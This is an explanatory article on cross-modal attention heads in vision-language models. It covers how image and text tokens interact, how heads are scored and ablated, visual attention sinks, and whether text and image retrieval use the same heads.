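# Cross-modal attention heads in vision-language models

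## How words and image patches meet in an attention head

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and usually produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph or a transcription of a receipt. Most current models of this kind are transformers, like text-only language models, and many of them process the image and the text as one long sequence of vectors. Components called attention heads move information between positions in that sequence. A model has hundreds of them, and some, called cross-modal heads, move information between the image and the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, study these heads to find out how an answer comes to depend on an image and why it sometimes doesn't.

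### One sequence from two kinds of input

A vision-language model first converts text and images into vectors of the same length. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. A vision encoder turns the image's grid of patches into a grid of vectors, and a small learned connector projects these into the space of the word vectors. *LatentLens* (2026) describes this as a common way to convert a language model into a vision-language model. The pretrained language model is called the language backbone, and the projected vectors are called image tokens.

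LLaVA, an open model that many interpretability studies use, originally had a very simple connector. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiply the encoder's features by one trainable matrix. The version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) analyses cuts a square image into 576 patches, which yield 576 image tokens, and places these tokens before the text. The connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL combines each 2×2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

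From here on the model keeps one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, bases its whole method on this fact. If the answer "dog" depends on a patch of fur in the photograph, then at least one head moved information out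 of that patch's position.

### One head, step by step

Take a head at position $i$, the attending position. Three learned matrices turn the residual stream into a query for the attending token, and into a key and a value for every token it might attend to:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The head compares its query with each key by a dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

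$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The mask $M_{ij}$ is 0 where the model permits attention and $-\infty$ where it forbids it, which makes the weight exactly zero. The head then averages the values with these weights and passes the result through an output matrix:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\, r_i$$

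The model adds the head's output to the residual stream at position $i$, along with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Because these outputs are summed, it is meaningful to subtract a single head's output and observe the effect.

Some models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Qwen3-VL-2B has 16 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, according to the configuration in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). Two heads that share a set can still attend to different positions because each has its own queries.

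Elhage and colleagues observed that where a head attends, which is determined by the queries and keys, is separable from what information it moves, which is determined by $W_V$ and $W_O$. An attention map, the heat map over image patches that many papers print, shows only the attention weights computed from the queries and keys.

Suppose a toy head can attend from the last token of the prompt to three image tokens and two text tokens. Suppose also that some direction in the residual stream raises the probability of the word "dog", and that we measure each token's value (after $W_O$) along that direction alone.

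| Token | Weight | Value along "dog" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Image token 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image token 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text token 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text token 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 1.3 |

The head adds 1.3 to the stream along "dog", and the image supplies 1.2 of it. If we set the value of image token 1 to zero and change nothing else, the image still receives 0.8 of the attention, but the output along "dog" falls to 0.1, all of it from text. Something similar happens in real models, where some tokens, called attention sinks, draw heavy attention but carry little content.

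### Three ways to bring the image in

Which tokens a head may attend to depends on the architecture, and results from one design don't carry over to another without an argument.

*UNITER* (Chen, Li et al., 2019) is a joint encoder that runs an object detector over the image, embeds the detected regions and the words in a common space, and feeds both to a single transformer. Any token can attend to any other, of either modality. One training task hides a word, which the model must recover from the other words and the image. Another hides an image region, which the model must reconstruct from the remaining regions and the caption. This rewards the model for passing information from text to image positions as well.

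*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) processes images and text in separate networks and connects them through cross-attention layers. Each block of the text network has one of these layers between its self-attention layer and its feed-forward network. The queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image encoder, so the heads in these layers pass information only from the image to the text. The text network can run as an encoder, where words attend to each other in both directions, or as a decoder, where words attend only to earlier ones. Both modes share the same cross-attention layers. For question answering, BLIP first encodes the image and question together, then passes the combined representation to an answer decoder.

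LLaVA and Qwen3-VL put image tokens into the input of a decoder, and the backbone's ordinary self-attention processes image and text tokens together, without a separate channel. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the general approach prefix-style conditioning.

| Design | Where the modalities meet | Text can read image | Image can read text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder (UNITER) | Self-attention in every layer | Yes | Yes |
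| Cross-attention (BLIP) | An added layer in each text block | Yes | No |
| Decoder with the image first (LLaVA, Qwen3-VL) | The backbone's self-attention | Yes | Only text placed before the image |

The last cell of the table follows from the causal mask. A decoder generates one token at a time, so its mask sets $M_{ij} = -\infty$ whenever $j > i$, which prevents any position from attending to a later one. If the image occupies positions 1 to 576 and the question starts at 577, every question token can attend to every image token, but no image token can attend to the question. The image tokens' vectors are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and most cross-modal attention in these models goes from text tokens to image tokens.

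However, whether text tokens can attend to image tokens depends on their order in the prompt. Liu and colleagues randomly placed the first question before or after the image when training LLaVA. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it, but not vice versa. Only tokens that come after both, at the end of the prompt and in the answer, can attend to both.

Text tokens also differ in what they attend to. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in LLaVA-1.5-13B, nine neighbouring layers at a time, on six types of question about photographs. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in the lowest layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Stopping the last prompt token from attending to the image had very little effect in most of the tasks, but stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about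 30%. Much of the information from the image therefore seems to move in two steps, from the image to the question and then from the question to the last position. A head that performs the second step attends from text to text but may still carry visual information. Because the researchers blocked every head in those layers at once, the experiment shows which layers and positions the information passes through, but not which heads carry it.

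Papers label the direction of cross-modal attention differently. Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, call a head in UNITER an "image-to-text head" when some image token places more than half of its attention on text. Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from image to question for the opposite case, where the question attends to the image, because information then flows towards the text.

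Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which adds further visual features to the residual stream in the first three decoder layers. These features are added at positions that already hold image tokens, so heads still have to fetch them from there, but the value a head fetches now mixes several versions of the image. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) separated the versions by recolouring one object in a photograph at only some of the points where image features enter the decoder, then asking for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when the object was recoloured only at the later entry points, against 5% when it was recoloured only at the input. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only at the input changed 65 to 74% of answers, and recolouring only at the later points changed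 none. The later features did affect the 32B model on synthetic images with conflicting stripe directions, where they switched 20% of answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. An experimenter who swaps the image only at the input may therefore leave part of the original in place.

The other change is that there are fewer heads of the kind described above. *ReLoop-UME* reports that 18 of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 decoder layers use linear attention, which needs less compute and has no softmax weights. The remaining six layers have 8 of these heads each, for a total of 48, compared with 448 in Qwen3-VL-2B.

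### Ways of intervening on a head

Researchers can't determine what a head does from its weights alone, so they change something inside the model and observe the effect on its answer. The toy head, whose original output was 1.3, helps show how the methods differ.

*Masking* covers two operations that papers don't always distinguish. An experimenter can stop a head from attending to chosen tokens by setting their mask entries to $-\infty$, which Zhang and colleagues call attention knockout, or can delete the head's output. Deleting the output leaves 0. Blocking the three image tokens gives an output of 0.5 rather than the text's original 0.1, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight and each text token's weight rises to 0.5.

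*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. If the average along the "dog" direction is 0.4, then 0.4 replaces this photograph's value of 1.3. Later layers still receive a vector similar to those they usually get, but it contains nothing specific to this photograph.

*Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) run a model on a "clean" image, such as a puppy lying on grass, and on a "corrupt" image that differs only in showing a goat instead. They then insert clean values into the corrupt run and measure how far the probability of "puppy" recovers. Earlier work corrupted the image with random noise. In their tests on BLIP's feed-forward layers, the noise method identified only the last layer as important, while the matched pairs also identified the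 middle layers.

*Steering* forces chosen heads to attend to a selected region of the image. In the toy head, moving all 0.8 of the image attention onto image token 1 raises the output to 1.7, while moving it onto image token 2 lowers the output to 0.1.

A large effect from any of these interventions is evidence that the head matters when that intervention is applied. If there is no effect, the result is harder to interpret because other heads may supply the same information.

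### Three claims about a head

Papers describe heads as "cross-modal" or "multimodal" in at least three senses, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

**Cross-modal reading** means that a head at a token of one modality takes information from tokens of the other. High attention weight on the image is a reason to suspect it. But the zeroed toy head also puts high weight on the image and takes no useful information from it, so the claim also needs evidence that the values carry something relevant or that the answer changes when an experimenter blocks the head from attending to the image tokens.

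A **shared head** serves the same function for text evidence and image evidence. To test for one, researchers need two matched sets of inputs that present the same facts, one in sentences (such as "the dog is brown") and the other in pictures. The head has to do the same job in both sets, and removing it should hurt the model's performance on both. It also helps to know how often randomly chosen heads from the same layers would pass this test, because all the heads in a layer that matters for everything will look shared. A head that constantly reads images isn't necessarily shared, since it can be useless when the fact is in the text.

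**Integration** means producing an output that depends jointly on image and text. The toy head, as it stands, doesn't show this because its output is the sum of two separate contributions, 1.2 from the image and 0.1 from the text. With its attention weights held fixed, a head can only add. Joint dependence has to come from the attention weights, which compare a query influenced by the question with keys influenced by the image, or from the later feed-forward networks.

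A test for it varies image and text independently. Take one photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and its mirror image, and ask of each "Which animal is on the left?" and "Which animal is on the right?" Neither the photograph nor the question determines the answer by itself. Let $s$ be the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat", and compute

$$\Delta = \big[s(\text{left}, \text{photo}) - s(\text{right}, \text{photo})\big] - \big[s(\text{left}, \text{mirror}) - s(\text{right}, \text{mirror})\big]$$

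$\Delta$ is zero if the effects of image and text simply add, and 4 if the model answers all four cases correctly with scores of +1 and −1. A small nonzero $\Delta$ in a head's output is weak evidence that the head usefully combines image and text. Softmax weights sum to 1, so a text token that attracts more attention lowers the share of every image token, which produces some interaction by itself. A large $\Delta$ in the model's answers does not show which head combines them. Showing that a particular head does so requires the same four-way comparison on its output, and an intervention showing that the answer depends on that output.

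## Finding candidate heads from where they attend

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Testing them all by intervention requires rerunning the model on a set of images for each head, whereas one run per image records the attention weights of every head. Researchers therefore usually rank the heads by where they attend and intervene only on those at the top. However, several common rankings also give high scores to heads that take almost no information from the image.

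### Early searches in joint encoders

In 2020 Cao and colleagues searched the 144 attention heads in the base version of UNITER for cross-modal heads. They counted a head as cross-modal on a given image and caption if at least one image token put more than half of its attention on the caption. They tested the heads on Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs with annotated links between noun phrases and image regions. The most consistent head qualified with probability 0.92, at least one head never qualified, and 15% of the heads (about 22) qualified more than half the time.

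The rule is lenient because one region is enough to satisfy it, and UNITER typically receives 36 or more regions per image. That region can attend to any text tokens, so a patch of sky that attends mostly to a comma would count.

In a second, stricter measurement, the researchers took a head's largest weight from each region to any word of its linked noun phrase and compared it with the weight on a random noun phrase. For animals, the best head averaged 0.285 on the right phrase and 0.139 on a random one. For people, the figures were 0.165 and 0.106. The same head had the highest average in all four cases, so part of its weight goes to noun phrases whether or not they match. The weights from text to image were smaller, at 0.137 against 0.047 for animals and 0.040 against 0.040 for clothing.

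The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region belonged together. It was right 52.04% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much better at identifying the type of link, such as animal or vehicle (75.10%, compared with 12.5% for guessing). Some heads clearly respond to matching pairs on average, but their attention weights are barely useful for predicting whether a particular pair matches.

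In *VL-InterpreT*, Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented a visualization tool that computes summary statistics for every head. They tried it on KD-VLP, another model in which words and image tokens attend to each other. Head 8 of layer 11 had the highest mean cross-modal attention across both directions. For a word that refers to a person in the image, they also correlated the attention map (text reads image) with a segmentation model's outline of that person. Head 9 of layer 8 scored particularly high on this correlation, so the two measures highlighted different heads. They call text reading image "image-to-text", the reverse of Cao and colleagues' usage.

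### A general score

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, show that most later methods fit one formula. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a sample $s$, which is an image with a question or description, the score is

$$\Theta_{\ell,h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\!\left[A^{\ell,h}_{tj}\right], \qquad \bar{\Theta}_{\ell,h} = \Omega_{s \in S}\left[\Theta_{\ell,h}(s)\right]$$

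Here $Q_s$ is the set of attending positions, and $K_s$ is the set of image tokens that overlap the target region, such as an annotator's box around the dog the question asks about. $\Phi$ turns the weights on that region into a number, and $\Omega$ combines these numbers across samples into one score per head.

Attention can be measured from prompt tokens, where the model processes the question, or from answer tokens, where it produces the response. In Park and colleagues' tests, this choice mattered more than the other choices for finding heads whose removal hurts the model's performance.

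$\Phi$ can be the sum of the head's attention weights on the region, or an indicator that equals 1 if the head's most-attended token lies inside the region and 0 otherwise.

$\Omega$ can be an average or a selection frequency, which is how often a head ranks near the top. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the target in one photograph and none in three others, while a second head puts 0.2 on it in all four. The first head has the higher average (0.225 against 0.2), but the second ranks higher in three of the four photographs.

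Park and colleagues score heads using answer tokens, a sum and an average, and call the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. In the four models they studied most closely, fewer than 15% of heads scored above 0.001 and at most 4% scored above 0.005, which by the formula is half a percent of a head's attention. Although these scores are small, the ranking is stable. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5 to 10 annotated examples gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 did.

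The choice of target region also matters. Suppose a question asks about a dog that covers ten image tokens. Head A puts 0.05 of its attention on each of the ten, 0.4 on the token that marks the start of the prompt and 0.1 on the question. Head B puts 0.6 on one token showing a bare wall and 0.4 on text.

| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the whole image | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Attention on the dog (sum) | 0.5 | 0 |
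| Is the most-attended token on the dog? | No | No |

Head B ranks first by total image attention, but head A ranks first by attention on the dog. The indicator doesn't distinguish the two heads, because head A spreads its attention over the dog and its largest single weight is on the start token.

### Localization heads and visual heads

Annotated boxes are expensive, so some methods replace the target region with a measure of how compact the attention map is. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this approach to find what they call localization heads. They take 1,000 images from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object, and measure attention from the phrase's last token, which may be just a full stop.

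They first discard heads with little total image attention. They sort the heads by their average and place the cutoff where the curve bends most sharply, which is 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each image they then arrange the remaining heads' weights in a grid, mark every cell above the mean, and group touching cells into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$. The spatial entropy of the map is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i)\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_k |C_k|}$$

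A map with a single cluster has entropy 0, and one with two equal clusters has entropy $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The method selects the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each image, then ranks heads by how often they were selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 came first and head 13 of the same layer second.

Heads A and B would both pass. Each puts more than 0.24 of its attention on the image, and each has an entropy of 0 if the dog's tokens form one cluster. Kang and colleagues later ran a check that separates such heads, comparing the attention maps with annotated outlines of the objects. Heads with a higher selection frequency overlapped more with the right object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

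They then combined the maps of just three heads and drew a box around the result. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this scored 86.5% on RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned for such tasks, scored 87.0%, and GroundVLP, an earlier method that needs no training, scored 65.0%.

This is good evidence that the maps contain the object's location, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to answer questions. The attending position is at or near the end of the prompt, and when Zhang and colleagues stopped the last prompt token of LLaVA-1.5-13B from attending to the image, performance on most tasks barely dropped.

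*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) also selects heads without annotated regions. It uses 1,500 samples from TextVQA and picks heads in five models by the share of their attention that falls on the image and the entropy of that attention across image tokens. A measure of this kind would rank head B, which concentrates on one token, above head A, whose attention covers a whole dog.

In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) start with total image attention. They gave nine LLaVA variants counting questions with single-digit answers and measured attention from the answer token to the image, averaged over 5,700 samples. In the general formula, this is a sum and an average with the whole image as the target region. They also computed the sum over the box the question refers to.

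A head can have high total image attention without selecting anything in the image. The prompts averaged 650 tokens, of which 576 were image tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put 89% of it on the image. When LLaVA 1.6 raised the number of image tokens to about 1,500, almost every head in the 7B version attended more to the image, which Bi and colleagues attribute partly to the additional tokens. The attention patterns also differed between benchmarks.

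They therefore added a concentration measure $C$, which is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the attention weights, and combined the two:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{j \in I} A_j\,\bigl(1 + C \cdot f(\ell)\bigr), \qquad f(\ell) = \frac{k}{\ell + \epsilon} + a e^{-b\ell}$$

where $I$ is the set of image tokens and $k$, $a$, $b$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. The function $f$ is largest in the lowest layers. The unadjusted weights do show heavy image attention in the first layers, followed by a dip and a second rise, but this formula adds a bonus for early heads on top. A count of top-scoring heads by layer is therefore poor evidence that visual heads sit early in the model.

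This problem has less effect on their comparison across models. Head measurements correlated above 0.8 between variants of the same language backbone but below 0.1 between different model families, so a list of visual heads from one family is of little use in another.

| Method | Attending position | What it measures | How samples combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER rule | Any image token | Whether attention on the caption exceeds 0.5 | Frequency |
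| Localization heads | Last text token | Total image attention, then compactness | Frequency |
| Visual heads (Bi) | Answer token | Total image attention, concentration and layer | Average |
| Visual retrieval heads | Answer tokens | Attention on the target region | Average |

### Visual attention sinks

Real models often attend to the image much as head B does. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend heavily to certain irrelevant patches, which are the same whether the word is "knife" or "cup". The paper calls these patches visual attention sinks.

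A sink token can be recognised from its residual stream, without looking at the attention weights. A few dimensions hold enormous values, and they are the same dimensions that stand out in the start token, a well-known attention sink in text-only models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1415 and 2533, as in Llama 2, from which its backbone descends. The detector divides the largest of these values by the typical size of the vector's entries:

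$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} x[d']^2}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$. On 100 questions, the heavily attended image tokens fell into two clearly separate groups on this measure. Sinks appear as early as layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

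They lie in the background only slightly more often than other image tokens (90.5% versus 82.9% on one dataset, 93.7% versus 90.5% on another), so a researcher couldn't reliably pick them out by eye.

To see whether the model needs these tokens, Kang and colleagues masked them by stopping text tokens from attending to them. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, performance barely changed. Masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly.

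The researchers acknowledge that the two conditions aren't fully comparable. They drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas sinks persist from layer to layer. With eight tokens per layer, the random condition could affect up to 256 different image tokens across 32 layers, though each only briefly. Forcing attention weights to zero also puts the model in a state that doesn't normally occur. Still, the small effect of masking the sinks is hard to reconcile with the idea that they supply much of the visual evidence for these answers.

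Models may develop sinks partly because softmax weights must sum to 1. A head with no useful information to copy must still attend somewhere, and attending to a token that adds almost nothing to the output is harmless. How particular image patches become sinks during training is an open question.

Because of sinks, a head's total image attention is weak evidence of cross-modal reading. To correct for this, Kang and colleagues propose discarding heads that put less than 0.2 of their attention on the image, then computing the share of each remaining head's image attention that falls on non-sink tokens. If the wall patch is a sink, head A scores 1 and head B scores 0.

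The result depends on which token the head attends from. When the model wrote "Subway", more heads passed the test at the fragment "Sub", which the model had to get from the image, than at the word "in", which it could infer from the question. The correction doesn't check whether a head attends to the right object, so a head fixed on an irrelevant patch that isn't a sink would also score 1. Some methods address this by subtracting the attention measured under an uninformative question.

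### Does attention explain the answer?

Some researchers treat attention weights as a measure of how much a model relies on each input. Cao and colleagues studied UNITER, which makes its predictions from the final vector of a summary token. They found that this token attended more to text than to the image, especially in the intermediate layers, and concluded that the model depends more on text.

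Aflalo and colleagues present attention maps as insight into why a model fails. In one example, KD-VLP was asked about the colour of someone's clothing and answered "white", but the dress was maroon. The map showed attention on white feathers.

This view has some merit, because the attention weights are part of the computation and a head can't take information from a token with zero weight. Attention to the feathers would also explain the wrong answer. But nobody blocked that attention to see whether the answer changed.

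Park and colleagues argue that attention on the right region doesn't show that a head is necessary, so they masked their top-scoring heads to check. A later paper, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), audits visual-head discovery scores and also discusses necessity and the pitfalls of random controls.

An attention map can mislead even when the attended token isn't a sink. The token's vector may contain information from other parts of the image, since an image token in LLaVA can attend to every image token before it.

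Attention maps can also miss visual information that reaches a head through text tokens, which weakens the inference that UNITER depends mostly on text. Cao and colleagues found that image and text vectors become harder to tell apart in UNITER's last few layers. But the two were still fairly distinct in the intermediate layers, where attention favored text most strongly, so the objection is weaker there.

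A partial remedy is to weight attention by the value vectors. The length of token $j$'s contribution to the head's output at position $i$,

$$c_{ij} = \lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert,$$

is small if either the weight or the value is small. In their work on sinks, Kang and colleagues computed this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that sink tokens contribute significantly less than other image tokens, despite the attention they receive. Suppose $W_O v_j$ has length 2 for each dog token and 0.05 for the wall. Each dog token then contributes 0.1 to head A's output, while the wall contributes 0.03 to head B's, even though its attention weight is twelve times as large.

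However, a vector's length doesn't capture its direction. A vector that has no effect on the probability of "dog" counts as much as an equally long one that raises it. Two contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in the head's output, but their lengths still add up. A large contribution may also have no effect on the answer, because later layers may not use it.

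## Whether text and image evidence use the same heads

A vision-language model can receive a fact as a sentence or a picture, and a shared head would retrieve it from either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* by hiding text and images in long prompts and comparing the heads that attend to them. On average, about half of the top heads for text were also top heads for images. When the hidden image was a picture of a sentence, the overlap rose to about four fifths.

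### Needles in a haystack

In text-only language models, researchers call a head a retrieval head if it attends most to a word in the prompt while the model copies that word into its answer. This definition doesn't work for a photograph, which contains no word to copy, so Li and colleagues score a head only by whether it attends to the right place.

Each prompt contains one relevant item (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long mixture of web text and images (the haystack). The prompts cover four tasks.

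| Task | Needle | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | A sentence, such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse" | Answer a question about it |
| Rendered-text retrieval | The same sentence, drawn as an image | Answer the same question |
| Image retrieval | An image placed inside a larger image | Pick the matching image from several options |
| Identical-image retrieval | An image on its own | Decide whether it appears in the haystack |

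A head's score $S_h$ is the total attention that a question token pays to the needle, averaged over the question's tokens. To get a calibrated score, the researchers subtract a null score from a second run on the same haystack, with "N/A" in place of the question:

$$S_h^{\text{cal}} = S_h - S_h^{\text{null}}$$

If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the needle whatever the question is, perhaps because the needle contains an attention sink, its calibrated score is 0. A head that puts 0.25 on the needle under the real question and 0.05 under the null question "N/A" scores 0.20 and ranks higher. The wording of the null question hardly matters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four other wordings, including a string of unrelated words, each kept at least 57 of the top 58 heads for image retrieval.

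Li and colleagues ran the tasks on two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, with prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In every model and task, between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score.

The remaining heads still carry some of the signal. When the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to rank document pages by relevance to a question, the right page came first 64.7% of the time with the selected heads and 61.8% of the time with an average over every head in the model.

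### How much the sets overlap

For each task, Li and colleagues took the top 5% of heads, which is 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and counted how many also appeared in another task's top 5%. Text and image retrieval shared 18% to 64% of their top heads, depending on the model and prompt length, with a mean of 51%. Text and rendered-text retrieval shared 50% to 92%, with a mean of 79%.

Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets of $k$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $k^2/N$ heads on average, a fraction $k/N$ of each set. For sets the size of the top 5%, the expected overlap is 5% of each set, or about 3 heads out of 58.

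That baseline is too low if both sets favour the same layers. Let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the number of heads that the two sets have in layer $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ the number of heads in that layer. If the choice within each layer is random, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

If a model has 36 layers of 32 heads, and both sets of 58 heads are spread evenly over the same nine layers, they draw on only 288 heads. The expected overlap is then 58/288, or 20%. The lowest overlap that Li and colleagues found, 18%, could arise this way. An expected overlap of 51% would require both sets to fit into fewer than four layers.

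The overlap expected by chance is even higher for Gemma 3. About one in six of its layers can attend to the whole prompt, while the others attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. The researchers searched only the full-prompt layers but still kept 39 heads in Gemma3-12B, or 5% of all heads in the model. These came from about 128 candidates, so two random selections of 39 would share about 30% of their heads. An overlap of 50% is therefore much weaker evidence that text and images use the same heads in Gemma 3 than in Qwen3-VL.

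The overlap we can measure between text and image retrieval is also limited, because even repeating the same task on new examples doesn't give exactly the same heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads found from separate samples overlapped by 95% for text retrieval and 85% for image retrieval. In Gemma3-12B, they overlapped by 92% and 97%. This variation is too small to explain why text and image retrieval share only half of their heads.

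Modality may not explain the whole difference either, because the tasks also differ. The model answers a factual question about a sentence in the text task, but has to match a small part of a picture to one of several options in the image task. Image retrieval is also harder. At about 128,000 tokens, a model that answers every text question may still fail many of the image ones, and no head in Qwen3-VL-8B averaged more than 0.10 on the image needle, compared with 0.42 for the best head on text.

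Rendered text is a better comparison because the question and the fact stay the same and only the format changes. The high overlap suggests that the choice of heads depends heavily on the kind of content. But a picture of a sentence is an unusual image, so this result may not hold when a photograph of a brown dog is compared with the words "the dog is brown".

### Prompt length and surrounding content

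The top heads also change as the prompt gets longer, even when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues found that 71% of the top heads for text retrieval at 8,000 tokens were still in the top 5% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 60% for image retrieval. For images, changing the prompt length therefore replaces almost as many heads as switching from images to text.

In Qwen3-VL-32B, the image retrieval heads that appeared only with short prompts were at layer 33 on average, while those that appeared only with long prompts were at layer 52. The researchers suggest that finding an image among many distractors may require vectors that more layers have processed.

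The content around the needle also affects which heads rank highest. In one experiment, images replaced part of an all-text haystack while the needles stayed the same. When images made up 40% of the haystack's units, the top text heads still overlapped 87% with their original set, but the top image heads overlapped only 72% with theirs. Comparisons of text and image heads should therefore use the same haystack for both.

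### Masking the retrieval heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Li and colleagues set all of the heads' attention weights to zero after the softmax, which deletes the heads' output. They masked the heads both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. Masking them only during generation did much less damage, so part of the retrieval happens while the model processes the prompt.

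Masking every head that ranked in the top 5% for any of the four tasks lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on two benchmarks of questions about long documents, from 48.2% to 5.7% on MMLongBench-Doc and from 71.2% to 8.9% on SlideVQA. Masking random heads lowered the scores to 32.2% and 52.6%, respectively.

Masking random heads lowered scores by 16.0 and 18.6 points. Masking dozens of heads at once seems to damage the model regardless of which heads they are, perhaps because later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. The effect specific to the retrieval heads is closer to the difference between masking them and masking random heads, which is 26.5 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 43.7 on SlideVQA.

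For a stricter control, the researchers chose random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads. They tested this on image retrieval, masking 58 heads each time.

| Heads masked in Qwen3-VL-8B | Image retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Random | 35.7% |
| Random, layer-matched | 22.8% |
| Image retrieval heads | 0.0% |

Masking layer-matched heads accounts for 32 of the 55 points lost, so more than half of the damage comes from removing that many heads from those layers. The score also dropped to zero, but a model that guessed among the options would sometimes be right, so the masked model had probably stopped giving usable answers in many cases. On MMLongBench-Doc, masking the top 5% of image retrieval heads made 6% of outputs repeat the same phrase until the token limit, and masking the top 10% raised this to 28%.

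Path-specific masking avoids part of this problem. The researchers blocked the 58 heads from carrying information from the needle to the question and the answer, but left their other functions intact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% on text retrieval and from 55% to 0% on image retrieval. Because the heads lost only their access to the needle, these drops are strong evidence that the same heads retrieve information from both text and images.

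Each needle task was tested with its own heads, so the results are not evidence that text and images share heads. Showing that would require a crossed test, in which researchers find the heads with text and then mask them on images, or the reverse. Even then, a large drop in accuracy might not mean that the top heads are all the same. Li and colleagues found heads with short prompts and masked them in the longest prompts. Accuracy fell to 0% on images and 9.1% on text, even though the two prompt lengths share only some of their top heads.

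### Reading text in images

Two groups have run crossed tests on optical character recognition (OCR), the task of reading text in an image, and reached opposite conclusions. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that OCR heads are distinct from text retrieval heads, while *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that OCR largely reuses the text retrieval heads.

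Baek and colleagues rendered long texts as images and asked the model for a passkey or a sentence hidden in them. A head's OCR score is the fraction of the answer's tokens for which the model generates the correct token and the head attends most to an image token over the right characters. They count a head as an OCR head if its score averages above 0.1 and exceeds 0.1 on at least a tenth of the 1,200 test prompts.

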